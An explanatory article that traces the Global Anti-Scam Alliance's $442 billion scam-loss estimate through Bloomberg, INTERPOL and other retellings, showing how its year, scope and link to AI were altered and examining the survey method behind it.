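# The $442 billion estimate of scam losses and the part AI plays in it

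## What Bloomberg reported in October 2026

A scam tricks a person into handing over money, or information that someone later uses to take money. The common kinds are old. A stranger feigns love, offers an investment that does not exist, or pretends to be a bank, a police officer or a relative. Scammers now find victims by phone, text message and social media in almost every country, and many victims tell no one, so any worldwide total of losses is an estimate. In 2026, officials and journalists widely quoted an estimate of $442 billion from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit in The Hague that surveys the public about scams.

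Many readers saw the estimate in a Bloomberg story of about 10 October 2026, "AI's Supercharging a Scam Economy Bigger Than the Cocaine Trade". Citing GASA, Bloomberg reported that people in 42 countries had lost $442 billion to scammers "last year". Newspapers in Russia and Taiwan retold the story within two days. The account of Bloomberg's argument below relies on the fullest retelling, *Victims Lost $442 Billion Last Year! AI Is Accelerating the Global Scam Economy*, from the Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (2026), rather than on Bloomberg's own text.

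### The argument of the story

Most of the story is about how scammers organise themselves. In recent years, the typical large operation was a guarded compound in Southeast Asia. As police close in on the compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia, some crime groups with links to China are moving into Africa and Sri Lanka, and scam operations have turned up as far away as Dubai, Albania and Ukraine. The newer groups work from flats, hotels and vehicles. They can stay small because they buy what they need online: stolen data, fake accounts, ready-made websites, money laundering, and AI software, including tools for making deepfakes (synthetic audio, images or video that imitate a real person). After a raid they rebuild quickly or move on. The scams have also become faster. Nearly two-thirds of victims now pay within 24 hours of the first contact, whereas "pig butchering", in which a scammer courts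 a victim before taking the money, needs weeks or months of preparation. Sean Letz, who heads cyber security in Asia for the insurance and risk adviser Marsh Risk, told Bloomberg that scamming had become too cheap and too easy for companies to fight one scheme at a time.

Researchers who study organised crime describe the same dispersal. UNICRI, the United Nations crime research institute, found in its *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026) that industrial-scale scam operations kept expanding and spreading out in the first half of 2026 despite heavier crackdowns. In *A World of Deceit* (2026), Amerhauser and Goodwin mapped scam centres for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, and found them in prisons and pre-trial detention centres, in apartments, villas and small offices, and in large compounds. They list the sale of criminal services among the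 factors that greatly increase what such groups can do, alongside political protection, money, people, geopolitics and loose networks between groups. They treat technology as one of several reasons for the spread.

None of this shows how much of the $442 billion goes to the groups in Bloomberg's story. UNICRI repeats an estimate, which the UN human rights office cited in February 2026, that cyber-scam operations worldwide take in about $64 billion a year, including more than $43.8 billion in the Mekong region. That is roughly one-seventh of GASA's total. The two estimates may define "scam operation" differently, and either could be badly wrong. But if both are roughly right, most of the money GASA counts goes to people outside the operations that the $64 billion estimate covers.

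Small operations do not necessarily depend on AI either. The Next Web's June 2026 article *The scam economy is now bigger than Denmark's GDP* drew on the journalist Carlos Barragan's book about romance scammers in Lagos. Barragan spent years with four young men who had no compound or formal organisation and worked with a smartphone and an internet connection. They relied on text messages and their skill at exploiting loneliness far more than on synthetic video. This cheap, mobile scamming is older than the current AI tools, so its spread alone is not evidence of what AI has added.

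### How the claim changed in retelling

Bloomberg stated in its headline that AI is speeding up scams and that scams involve more money than the cocaine trade. Some editors combined the two claims. The Russian business daily Vedomosti (2026) headed its item *Bloomberg: Residents of 42 Countries Lost $442 Billion to Scammers Using AI*. Verpeta (2026) made the link more direct in *AI Technologies Helped Scammers Take $442 Billion, Media Write*. Verpeta wrote on the Russian state broadcaster's website that internet scammers had used AI to take the entire sum. GASA did not ask the people it surveyed whether AI had played a part in the scam, so the $442 billion is not a measure of AI crime, though a reader of either piece would conclude that it was.

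A third Russian outlet, Life.ru (2026), caught the problem on the same day. In *Scams Costlier Than the Cocaine Market*, it explained that the sum covers losses from all scams, not only those in which someone used a neural network. But the second half of its headline was about AI helping scammers steal hundreds of billions. People who read only the headline would have come away with much the same belief as Vedomosti's readers.

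Some of the coverage also dropped smaller qualifications. The Liberty Times and Life.ru both wrote that scam losses exceed "some" estimates of the cocaine trade, but Bloomberg's headline omits "some". The security company ZeroFox had counted about 10,600 fraudulent pages on nine platforms for building apps with AI. Verpeta reported this as a count of AI-made phishing pages and didn't mention the nine platforms. All three Russian pieces attributed the losses to internet scammers, although GASA's figure covers scams of every kind.

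The $442 billion figure had already been retold in a similar way that spring. In early March 2026 GASA's policy director, Andrei Skorobogatov, described it with some care. GASA's *Global Anti-Scam Alliance Policy Agenda 2026* presents it as an estimate for the 42 countries surveyed, and adds that 23% of 46,000 people said they had lost money to a scam in the past year. Less than two weeks later INTERPOL, the international police organisation, used the number in the second edition of its *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment*. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* quotes the passage: "one estimate suggests that global losses in 2025 totaled $442 billion". This wording is cautious about the size of the estimate, but it carelessly extends the estimate from 42 countries to the whole world and changes "the past year" to 2025.

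INTERPOL (2026) did credit GASA at the close of a fraud summit in Vienna on 17 March, when it called the sum "global losses from organized fraud and scams". The word "organized" was also new, and people who answer a survey can rarely know whether the thief belonged to an organised group. Others left GASA out. The Press Trust of India, in ThePrint's *Financial frauds cost global economy over USD 442 bn in 2025* (2026), reported that "over" $442 billion had left the world economy through financial fraud, citing INTERPOL. The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*, by a delegate to the summit, attributes the estimate to an INTERPOL report.

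The Next Web credited the $442 billion figure to INTERPOL and then wrote that GASA's own survey data had "corroborated" it. This is circular, because INTERPOL had taken the number from GASA. The figure can seem to have several sources when it appears under the names of a police organisation, a research institute and a news agency, but it is a single estimate.

If the estimate is right for the 42 countries, applying it to the whole world makes it too low, because people elsewhere lose money to scams too. Changing "scams" to "financial fraud" is a separate problem, because financial fraud also includes crimes against organisations. Help Net Security gives an example from INTERPOL's work, in which a workers' union in Massachusetts lost $6.4 million after criminals misused business email. GASA's figure would miss that loss because it comes from a survey of individuals about their own losses.

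GASA has also used the figure loosely. Its press release *Outseer Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member* puts the cost of scams at more than $442 billion "globally each year". This turns a single estimate for 42 countries into a yearly minimum for the world.

### The Global Anti-Scam Alliance

GASA is a membership organisation whose managing director is Jorij Abraham. It holds summits, runs working groups, publishes surveys and presses governments and companies to act. It also co-founded the Global Signal Exchange, a system for sharing signs of scam activity between organisations. Amazon's *Global Anti-Scam Alliance*, a page on the retailer's site about consumer protection, puts the membership at almost 150 organisations, including online platforms, financial institutions, technology companies and government bodies.

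Much of GASA's support comes from companies with a commercial stake in the subject. It charges for membership, and its *Our members* advertises flexible pricing for organisations of different sizes and sectors. Amazon joined the Global Board as a founding member in early 2024, then hosted and sponsored GASA's first summit in the United States that November. Google took a seat on the advisory board when it became a foundation member, alongside Amazon, Feedzai, Gogolook, ScamAdviser and Trend Micro, according to GASA's *Google joins Global Anti-Scam Alliance*. The security vendor AnyTech365, itself a founding partner, also lists Mastercard, Visa, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and OpenAI among the alliance's supporters. OpenAI was also a partner in the launch of Scam.org, a GASA website with an AI assistant for people who have encountered a scam.

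Feedzai, which helped to produce the $442 billion figure, sells fraud-detection software to banks. Amazon's *Building a United Front Against Scams*, an interview with Abraham, names GASA and Feedzai as the makers of the 2025 *Global State of Scams* report, in which the figure appeared. Feedzai and the other security vendors in the alliance gain when their customers believe that fraud is enormous.

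The platforms and payment companies have mixed interests. A large total may help them argue for joint action with governments, but it also helps politicians who want platforms and banks to compensate victims. So readers can't tell from the membership list whether the figure is biased, or in which direction. But the figure does come from a campaigning body with sponsors. A national statistics office would normally publish its method in enough detail for outsiders to check, and it is fair to hold GASA to the same standard.

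### Encounters, losses and reports

Some of the confusion over scam statistics comes from mixing up counts of different things. "Scam" is a narrower term than "fraud". *ScamGPT* (2025), a primer on generative AI and fraud, defines scams as fraud in which the victim is deceived into *willingly* sending money or sharing personal information. A thief who copies a bank card and empties the account commits fraud but not a scam, because the cardholder did not willingly send the money. It is a scam if the thief calls pretending to be the bank and persuades the cardholder to make a transfer.

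A scam encounter is any contact with an attempted scam, whether or not it succeeds. A text message about a nonexistent parcel counts even if the recipient deletes it at once. Encounters are far more common than losses. A 2026 survey in Malaysia by GASA, Mastercard and the caller-identification service Whoscall found that 83% of adults had encountered a scam in the past year and 14% had lost money. APEC's *Scams, Trust and the Cost of Digital Growth* cites GASA's worldwide results, in which more than half of adults had encountered a scam and nearly one in four had lost money.

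Counts of scam encounters also depend heavily on what people consider a scam encounter. Amerhauser and Goodwin cite GASA's finding that 57% of adults had a scam experience in 2025, while Amazon cites GASA's 2025 report as saying that 70% had one in the past year. Neither figure is the share of adults who lost money.

Reported losses are those that victims have told an authority about, such as the police or a consumer protection agency. They are better documented than losses estimated from a survey, but they are bound to be too low because many victims never come forward. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, features a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. Its headline pairs a record $15.9 billion in reported scams with estimates of upwards of $500 billion a year. Neither that gap nor the silence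 of victims proves whether the estimates are accurate. GASA's $442 billion is a survey estimate, so it includes unreported losses, but it depends on people remembering their losses correctly and describing them honestly.

### The amount, the year and the role of AI

Bloomberg's claim has three parts, and any one could be wrong even if the others are right. The amount depends on how GASA extrapolated from the answers of 46,000 people to the populations of 42 countries. A few people reporting very large losses can change the estimate a lot, and so can a sample with a higher share of victims than the population.

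GASA surveyed people in February and March 2025 about the previous 12 months, most of which fell in 2024. But readers in October 2026 would naturally take "last year" to mean 2025, and both Vedomosti and Life.ru printed it that way.

AI's contribution to the losses is the hardest part to determine. Scammers can buy AI tools, and INTERPOL reports that deepfakes and chatbots make it easier to impersonate people whom victims trust. But AI adds to the losses only when the victim would otherwise have kept their money, and scammers may also use it to polish messages that would have worked anyway. The $442 billion estimate does not measure how often either happens.

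## Finding the survey behind the figure

The $442 billion estimate first appeared in GASA's *Global State of Scams 2025 Report* (2025). GASA announced it on 7 October 2025 in a press release, *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025), so the number was already a year old when Bloomberg used it. GASA's catalogue page, *Global State of Scams* (2025), shows 31 December 2025, which is easy to mistake for the date the estimate came out.

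### Who answered

The research agency Opinium surveyed 46,000 adults in 42 markets, using a 15-minute online questionnaire translated into local languages. "Markets" is more accurate than Bloomberg's "countries" because Hong Kong has its own sample. Most markets had 1,000 respondents. The United States had 2,500, Britain, France and Germany had 2,000 each, and Ireland had 500.

Respondents came from online panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys. Opinium set quotas for age, gender and region, then weighted the answers so that each sample matched the adult population on those characteristics, but it does not list education among them. About 49% of respondents had a university degree and only 5% had not finished secondary school, even though the survey covers poorer countries such as Pakistan, Nigeria and Kenya. Graduates are almost certainly over-represented in those countries.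 Because GASA also found that people with more education were more likely to lose money, this alone probably makes the loss rate somewhat too high. The survey also leaves out people who never go online, who could lose either more or less than everyone else.

GASA describes its percentages as shares of adults "globally", but they are averages over respondents. Weighting each region's loss rate by its number of respondents gives the published 23%. New Zealand's 1,000 respondents therefore count as much as India's 1,000, and Europeans make up 38% of the sample. A rate weighted by population could be quite different. The dollar total doesn't have this problem, because GASA's worked example scales the losses up using a country's adult population.

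### The period the answers cover

The survey asked about the last 12 months, so the period it covers depends on when people answered. GASA's methodology page lists the interview dates as 26 February to 14 March 2025. People who answered on the first day were looking back to late February 2024, and those who answered on the last day were looking back to mid-March 2024. For each respondent, between 80% and 85% of the 12 months fell in 2024.

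Those dates belong to the American sample. The page also gives the American sample size and adult population. GASA's global report has no dates for the other 41 markets, but the country reports from the same survey give some information. GASA's *State of Scams in Denmark Report* (2025) came out on 22 April 2025, so the Danish interviews must have ended by then. Western Mail's *Brits encounter multiple scams* (2025) places the British losses "in the year to March". GASA's *State of Scams New Zealand Report* has its own entry for interview dates, which suggests Opinium may not have surveyed every market on the same days.

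Even without interview dates for every market, we can tell that the estimate is not a total for 2025, because GASA published it twelve weeks before the year ended. The 12 months before an interview fall mainly in 2025 only if the interview took place after the beginning of July, and the American, British and Danish interviews were all earlier.

### What counted as a scam and as a loss

GASA calculated the total from Question 13, which asked people how much money they had lost to scams altogether in the last 12 months. Respondents had to include money they later got back. About 30% of those who lost money recovered at least part of it, but GASA did not publish the amount recovered. The $442 billion is therefore a gross figure, larger than victims' final losses. For example, GASA quotes an Italian shopper whose bank refunded the payment for goods that never arrived, and that payment still counts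 as a loss under Question 13.

Before this, Question 8 took respondents through a list of scams and asked which had happened to them. It had twelve entries:

- shopping, investment, employment and charity scams
- "unexpected money" scams, such as a fake prize or inheritance
- impersonation of an official or a bank, and romance or relationship scams
- fake invoices, and blackmail or extortion
- identity theft
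- "money recovery" scams, in which someone offers to get back what an earlier scammer took
- other scams

Identity theft, unlike the rest of the list, is fraud but not a scam by the definition in the previous section. GASA describes it as someone using a person's card details without consent or breaking into their bank or email account, neither of which requires the victim to hand over anything. Of the respondents who answered Question 8, 42% said they had experienced identity theft. Having just seen it on a list of scams, they would reasonably have included any money they lost to it in their answer to Question 13, and GASA's published results do not show those losses separately.

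Some of the other descriptions are loose. Shopping scams include paying for a product that never arrived, which, read literally, covers an order from an honest shop that went bankrupt. A donation counts as a charity scam if the donor later *suspected* the charity was fake.

The scams on the list don't have to take place online either. Scammers most often made contact by phone call (53%) or text message (51%), ahead of email (47%), and 7% of those who lost money paid in cash.

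### The main results

GASA reported three rates, each for the 12 months before the interview.

| Region | Encountered a scam | Experienced a scam | Lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 76% | 66% | 24% |
| South America | 81% | 72% | 41% |
| Europe | 66% | 53% | 20% |
| Africa | 81% | 68% | 41% |
| Middle East | 68% | 51% | 25% |
| Asia | 67% | 53% | 19% |
| Oceania | 82% | 73% | 22% |
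| All respondents | 70% | 57% | 23% |

Kenya had the highest loss rate in Africa, at 53%. Oceania had the most scam experiences of any region but a loss rate slightly below average, which GASA takes as a hint that people there are more aware of scams.

The table also explains why Amazon gave a different rate from Amerhauser and Goodwin for the same thing in the previous section. GASA used its own terms loosely. Its managing director wrote in the report's introduction that 70% had had a "scam experience", but that is the rate for encounters. The headline of the press release refers to "scam encounters" among "over half of adults", but that is the rate for experiences.

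The 57% is hard to interpret. Most of the descriptions in Question 8 begin with the respondent paying money or giving away information, so a "yes" should mean that the scam worked. But GASA's summary page defines an experience as one that may or may not have succeeded, and many respondents seem to have read the question that way too. About 27,000 people answered it, and 54% of them said yes to shopping scams, which is roughly 14,700 people, or 32% of the whole sample. Taken literally, the question's wording would mean that all of them had paid for something in a shopping scam, yet only 23% of the sample said they had lost money to scams of any kind.

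One explanation is that people said yes to scams they had merely come across, which would make the 57% too high. Another is that they left refunded payments out of Question 13 despite the instruction, which would make the reported losses too low. The first seems likelier to account for most of the gap, because the people who answered Question 8 said yes to nearly five of the twelve types on average. About a third of them said yes to romance or relationship scams, which would mean, implausibly, that a fifth of all adults surveyed had given money or personal details to a false lover, friend or relative within a year. Question 8 is not used directly in the dollar total, but the same people answered Question 13 in the same sitting.

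GASA also gives two counts of the people who lost money. Its chart of average losses is based on 10,732 people, which matches the 23% loss rate, while its chart of payment methods is based on 11,447. Much of the difference comes from South America, where the larger count includes 1,109 of the 2,000 respondents, or 55%, compared with a published loss rate of 41%. GASA removed the people who reported the largest losses, but says this was at most about 50 respondents per country. The survey covered only Argentina and Brazil in South America, so these removals would explain no more than about a third of the gap there.

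Another GASA result probably reached Bloomberg's readers in altered form. The Liberty Times's claim that nearly two-thirds of victims now pay within 24 hours closely resembles GASA's finding that 64% of scams "happen within a day". But GASA asked everyone who said they had been scammed how long the most recent scam lasted, from the first contact with the scammer to the last. Fewer than half of those people had lost money, so the 64% doesn't measure how quickly victims pay. A single survey also can't show that scams have become faster.

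### Where AI appears in the report

GASA prints the wording of almost all the questions up to number 27, and none of them mentions AI. It does not print Question 12, but the findings include no result about AI. The closest result is that 21% of people, when asked why they thought they had been scammed, said the scam was very realistic or believable, which a scammer can achieve without AI by using a good script and a copied logo.

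The report's sponsors and partners do mention AI in their short forewords. A Mastercard executive wrote that AI was among the forces changing scams. JPMorganChase's head of trust and security expected more sophisticated schemes as the technology advances, and a Europol official warned about deepfakes and AI-written phishing messages. The chief executive of Feedzai, a fraud-prevention company, wrote that criminal groups increasingly trade AI models and that AI "must become the standard" in fraud prevention. They may all be right, but none cites a survey answer in support. A reader who skims the report will still see AI mentioned every few pages, alongside a very large estimate of losses.

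### How "the last 12 months" became 2025

The year changed in INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment*, published on 16 March 2026. The acting head of INTERPOL's financial crime centre had written one of the forewords to GASA's report, calling it an "important publication". INTERPOL's own assessment lists among its key findings that losses to financial fraud "in 2025 alone" had been estimated at $442 billion, and a footnote attributes this to "the 2025 estimate" from GASA. The mistake may well have started with that phrase, which can mean an estimate made in 2025 or an estimate *for* 2025.

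INTERPOL repeated the year in the main text, in the more cautious sentence that Help Net Security quoted. The footnote to that sentence links to GASA's press release, which refers to "the past 12 months", and gives 10 October 2025 as the date INTERPOL consulted the page. The figure therefore couldn't be a total for 2025, because the year hadn't ended.

INTERPOL also described losses in 42 markets as "global losses", and GASA is partly to blame. GASA wrote on its summary page that scammers took $442 billion "worldwide", and explained only in the methodology notes near the end that the figure covers the 42 markets surveyed. INTERPOL followed the more prominent wording.

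The assessment also put the estimate next to a series of claims about AI. INTERPOL wrote that it had placed "particular focus" on the technology, and the first finding listed in its press release was that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable (INTERPOL, 2026). That number came from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis and is unrelated to GASA's survey. But anyone who took the $442 billion figure from INTERPOL now found it in a document about fraud and AI.

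The Wilson Center, ThePrint and The Next Web all copied the year from INTERPOL. But INTERPOL left the year out when it closed the Vienna summit, a day after publishing the assessment.

That same month, Amerhauser and Goodwin also shifted the date of GASA's 57% to 2025. They put it beside an estimate that scams and fraud brought in more than $1 trillion in 2024. That is close to the $1.03 trillion in GASA's *International Scam Losses Over US $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024), which GASA had reached by a different method. A reader who compared that total with INTERPOL's would conclude that losses had more than halved in a year, but Help Net Security wrote in its headline that they "climb to" $442 billion. GASA advises caution when comparing the 2025 results with earlier ones.

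Although Bloomberg credited GASA, its "last year" might have come from INTERPOL's assessment, one of the articles based on it, or the "2025" in the title of GASA's report. The American losses in the estimate occurred roughly 19 to 31 months before Bloomberg's story. Much of that story is about what scammers could buy and do in 2026, such as using an AI app builder to put up a fake bank login page within minutes. The American part of the $442 billion excludes any losses that AI has added since the interviews ended in March 2025.

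## Recalculating the $442 billion

GASA made a separate estimate for each of the 42 markets and added the results together. It used the same formula each time:

estimated loss = loss rate × adult population × mean loss

The loss rate is the share of adults surveyed who said they had lost money to a scam in the previous 12 months. The mean loss is the average amount those people said they had lost. Multiplying the loss rate by the adult population gives an estimate of how many adults in the country lost money, and multiplying that number by the mean loss gives the total.

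### The American example

GASA's global report shows this calculation only for the United States, and the arithmetic is correct. Of the 2,500 Americans who answered, 558, or 22.3%, had lost money. The country has 267,081,433 adults, so GASA estimated that about 59.6 million of them had lost money. At a mean loss of $1,086.70, that comes to $64.8 billion, about 15% of the $442 billion.

For two other markets, dividing the total loss by the loss rate and the mean loss gives the adult population that the estimate implies. GASA's *State of Scams in New Zealand 2025 Report* (2025) reports that 223 of 1,000 respondents lost money, with a mean loss of NZ$3,351.50 and a national total of NZ$3 billion, which implies about 4 million adults. For the Philippines, BusinessWorld's *Over 60% of Filipinos targeted by financial scams, report says* gives a loss rate of 31%, a mean loss of 11,896.30 pesos and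 a national total of 280.5 billion pesos, which implies about 76 million adults. Both populations are about right. But GASA's global report does not give the loss rate and mean loss for every market, so readers cannot recalculate the $442 billion from it.

GASA still uses the formula, but its arithmetic is not always correct. *Measuring What Matters*, GASA's explanation of its 2026 method, gives a French example in which 2,901,896 victims lose an average of €1,573 each, for a total of about €4.65 billion. The correct product is €4.56 billion. The error is only 2% and doesn't affect the 2025 estimate, but readers can find it only because GASA printed the inputs.

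### How much one answer adds

Each American respondent stands for about 106,800 adults, so every dollar a respondent reports losing adds about $106,800 to the national total. The 558 people who lost money reported losing roughly $606,000 between them, which scales up to the full $64.8 billion.

A single false answer of $100,000 would therefore add about $10.7 billion. GASA's checks would probably catch an answer that large, but smaller false answers are harder to spot. If 50 of the 558 had lost nothing but each reported an average loss, they would account for about $5.8 billion of the total, though they make up only 2% of the American sample.

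Survey respondents can report false or inflated losses without lying. People in online panels usually get a small reward for each survey, and some rush. Others may include a loss from two years ago or a dispute with an honest shop. GASA acknowledges in its explanation of the 2026 method that victims may confuse promised profits with real losses. Someone who put $500 into a fake trading site and saw the displayed balance rise to $20,000 could easily report a $20,000 loss.

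Mistakes in the loss rate also tend to push it up, because most respondents have no loss to report. If 1% of the American respondents without a loss reported one by mistake, that would add 19 people to the count. If 1% of those with a loss forgot about it, that would remove only five or six.

In the largest countries, a single answer affects the estimate far more, because GASA interviewed only 1,000 people in each. The figures below for China and India use rounded adult populations.

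| Market | Respondents | Adults per respondent | Effect of one extra $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1,000 | about 4,000 | $4 million |
| Philippines | 1,000 | about 76,000 | $76 million |
| United States | 2,500 | about 107,000 | $107 million |
| India | 1,000 | about 1 million | $1 billion |
| China | 1,000 | about 1.1 million | $1.1 billion |

China and India together have about half the adults in the 42 markets but supplied 4% of the respondents. If one respondent in either country wrongly reported a loss of $10,000, that would add $10 billion or more to GASA's total, unless GASA removed the answer.

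### Sampling error

Even if everyone had answered accurately, a different sample of 2,500 Americans would have given a slightly different result. A confidence interval is the range of values consistent with a survey result, allowing for chance in sampling. For the American loss rate of 22.3%, the 95% interval is 20.7% to 24.0%. With the mean loss held fixed, that range gives a national total between $60.0 billion and $69.5 billion.

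This range is too narrow. The calculation assumes a random sample, but Opinium drew its respondents from an online panel and filled quotas. It also leaves out the error in the mean loss, which is almost certainly larger than the error it includes.

The error in the mean is the standard deviation of the losses (a measure of how widely they spread around the mean) divided by the square root of the number of people who reported a loss. GASA publishes neither the standard deviation nor the individual answers, but the percentage error in the American mean is larger than the one in the loss rate if the standard deviation is more than about 90% of the mean. Scam losses vary far more than that, since many people lose $50 and a few lose their savings. If the standard deviation were three times the mean, which is quite possible even after GASA removed the largest amounts, the uncertainty in the mean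 alone would give the American total a range of about $49 billion to $81 billion. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), which uses the same formula, has a mean loss of $4,371 with an interval from $2,055 to $7,725.

Some of these chance errors cancel out across the 42 markets, but less than one would expect with 46,000 respondents, because the estimate depends so heavily on a few big countries. A bias that all the markets share, such as online panels with too many graduates, doesn't cancel at all.

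### The case against loss surveys

A broader argument against such estimates long predates GASA's survey. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Florêncio and Herley of Microsoft Research examined surveys of losses from identity theft and phishing and concluded that readers should have no faith at all in the results.

They argue in part that false answers can distort survey estimates of rare crimes. If a crime affects 1% of people and another 1% invent survey answers, up to half of the survey's apparent victims would be inventing their losses. Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer questions about the crime, which would inflate the loss rate further.

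The problem of invented answers is milder for GASA, because 23% of its respondents reported a loss. For the true American rate to be 10%, about one in seven of the people who had lost nothing would have had to report a loss. That is too many to blame on lying, though confusion about the question could produce many wrong answers. The Star's *82% of Kenyans were targeted by fraud in 2024* (2025) reports that in a survey of Kenyans by the credit-reporting company TransUnion, 45% said they had lost money to fraud in the past year but only 11% said they had fallen victim to it. The two questions may have covered different periods or kinds of fraud, but a loss rate based on the first would be four times as high as one based on the second.

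The point that victims may be more willing to answer surveys applies more directly to GASA's survey. If people who had lost money were twice as likely as others to complete the survey, a true loss rate of 13% would show up as 23%. GASA does not say how many of the people it invited took part, or whether the invitation mentioned scams.

Florêncio and Herley also object that losses have a "heavy tail", meaning a few victims account for much of the money. A survey can represent the population well and still include too few of those victims to measure their losses. In a 2006 survey of about 5,000 people by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), researchers threw out two answers that did not fit the definition of identity theft or contradicted the record. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to an estimate of $15.6 billion. The FTC's estimates of identity theft losses were $47 billion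 two years before that survey and $54 billion two years after it. Either losses fell sharply in 2006 and then rose again, or the estimates were extremely noisy.

They also argue that errors in the reported amounts push the estimate up, because a reported loss can't be below zero but has no upper limit. A person who forgets a $500 loss takes $500 off the total, while a person who lost $500 and types an extra zero adds $4,500. They compare this to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners. The true averages must be equal when there are as many men as women. Most of the gap disappears among the 90% of respondents who report fewer than 20 partners, so a few men who report very high numbers seem to cause it.

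Florêncio and Herley use an invented example in their slides to show how little a margin of error can reveal about this. They imagine a country of 230 million people in which gamblers win $23 million in a week. A survey of 5,000 people reaches too many gamblers. Most of them exaggerate, and one claims to have won $1 million. The resulting estimate is about $48 billion. The survey company could still advertise a margin of error of 0.27%, because that figure accounts only for chance differences in who is sampled.

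Errors can also lower the total. If a woman who lost $300,000 is too ashamed to mention it, the total for the sample is $300,000 too low. People with losses that large may also be less willing to join a survey panel. A respondent can exaggerate a loss without limit but can conceal no more than the actual loss, though that can be a large amount. A survey alone can't show whether exaggeration or concealment has the larger effect.

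Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the mean loss with the median loss, which half of victims fall below. A mean three or four times the median is a warning that a few people dominate the result, and they would discard any estimate published without a median. GASA's global report gives no median, so by their standard readers should ignore the $442 billion estimate.

That seems too harsh. One of the surveys they criticised had an estimated three phishing victims, while GASA's mean losses come from 10,732 people. But their warning applies to smaller groups within GASA's survey. New Zealanders in the oldest age group lost an average of NZ$6,520, compared with NZ$1,823 for those aged 45 to 60. GASA interviewed about 100 people in the oldest group, and if they lost money at the national rate, the higher average comes from about 22 of them. One or two large losses could explain the difference.

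### Removing the largest amounts

GASA guarded against extreme answers mainly by trimming, which means removing the largest reported amounts before calculating an average. It removed at least the top 2% of amounts in every market, and 5% in some markets with more extreme answers. This greatly limits how much one person's answer can distort the average. If GASA cuts a fixed number of answers from the top, an invented loss of $1 million is removed, and at most one smaller amount that would otherwise have been cut stays in.

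Trimming also removes real losses. By Florêncio and Herley's formula, if losses were as unequal as American wealth, the top fraction P of victims would account for P raised to the power 0.242 of all losses. The top 2% would then have 39% of losses and the top 5% would have 48%. In that case, if everyone had told the truth, GASA's trimming would have cut the estimate by between two-fifths and a half.

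Some answers are false, and these are probably concentrated among the largest amounts. Removing the amounts above the cut-off improved the estimate if most of them were false, but the estimate is still too high if many false answers fell just below the cut-off. GASA does not publish the cut-off amounts or the averages before trimming, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trimmed estimate is too high or too low.

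It is also unclear how many people GASA removed. GASA says that the 5% cut meant removing up to 50 respondents in practice, which is 5% of the entire sample in a typical market of 1,000 people. But only about 230 of those people reported a loss, and 5% of 230 is about a dozen. Removing 50 would exclude more than a fifth of those who had lost money.

Uneven trimming may also explain some odd differences between countries. The mean loss was $2,885 in Austria and $153 in Sweden. Both are rich members of the European Union, and each had 1,000 respondents, so Austrian victims are unlikely to lose 19 times as much as Swedish ones. The gap seems more likely to come from a few large answers left in the Austrian data, although harsher trimming in Sweden would have a similar effect.

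### Why official reports are no substitute

The survey has many problems, but counting only the losses that victims report to the authorities would miss most victims. In GASA's survey, 13% of the people who had been scammed told the police, and Gallup found that victims or their families reported 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement.

In *A Pervasive Threat*, a presentation for the Aspen Institute, Bera (2026) compares the $12 billion that consumers reported losing to the FTC in 2024 with an estimate of $196 billion that adjusts for under-reporting. The adjusted figure is about 16 times the reported one, so it depends almost entirely on what the FTC assumes about victims who don't report their losses. Analysts usually have to learn about those victims from surveys, which have the problems that Florêncio and Herley described.

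Bera also presents another American survey, in which respondents who lost money were out nearly $2,400 on average after refunds. That scales up to $42.7 billion. This survey has weaknesses too, including questions that lump scams together with other fraud, but its total is also several times what consumers reported to the FTC. The flaws in GASA's method give good reason to doubt that Americans lost $64.8 billion, but not to think the true figure is close to $12 billion.

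### Losses in Nigeria and Kenya

GASA also compares each market's losses with its GDP, the value of everything its economy produces in a year. The highest shares were 11.3% in Nigeria, 10.9% in Kenya and 2.5% in Pakistan. In the United States, losses were 0.2% of GDP. GASA says developing nations have a higher proportion of their GDP stolen.

Scam losses of 10.9% of GDP in Kenya would imply a surprisingly large loss per victim. There, 53% of respondents said they had lost money, and adults make up a little over half of the population, so the average victim would have to have lost more than a third of GDP per head, or roughly $700 to $800. In South Africa, which is about three times as rich per head, GASA's mean loss was $130. Losses could in principle still reach 11% of GDP, because they are transfers of money, often between people in the same country.

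The Nigerian result is at least as odd. Nigeria's loss rate was no higher than Kenya's, so the average Nigerian victim must have lost more than 40% of GDP per head. The equivalent for the average American victim is a little over 1%.

Kenya's high loss rate is only a small part of the explanation, and the mean loss is more likely to be the problem. GASA's *State of Scams in Kenya* (2026), based on a survey with stricter checks, puts the share of adults with a "financial or data loss" at 36%, while GASA's *State of Scams in Nigeria* (2026) puts it at 22%. Using 36% in the 2025 calculation would still leave Kenyan losses at 7.4% of GDP. If the loss rate stayed at 53% but Kenyans lost the same average amount as South Africans, losses would be about 2% of GDP.

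The Kenyan figure could have gone wrong in several ways. Some respondents may have added a zero or reported profits that a scammer had promised them. The survey panel is probably another cause. Kenyans who answer online surveys are likely to be better off than most Kenyans and to have more money to lose, but GASA multiplies their average loss by a loss rate applied to the entire adult population, including poor farmers who rarely go online. It would be better to ask about losses in a survey that reaches those people, such as the Global Findex, the World Bank's survey on access to finance. TechAfrica News (2025) describes it as covering about 145,000 adults in 141 economies with nationally representative samples.

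Even if losses in these two countries were close to zero, GASA's total would fall by only about a tenth. But the error is visible there because their economies are small. In a rich country, a mean loss that was several hundred dollars too high would still look reasonable next to GDP, so the same kind of mistake could go unnoticed.

### Where the report contradicts itself

Some of GASA's text doesn't match its own charts. On the map of loss rates, Ireland has the highest in Europe, at 27%, but according to the summary a few pages later, Denmark "tops the list" in the region. GASA doesn't explain the discrepancy. It probably has little effect on the $442 billion, since both countries are small, but it suggests that nobody checked the summary against the final data.

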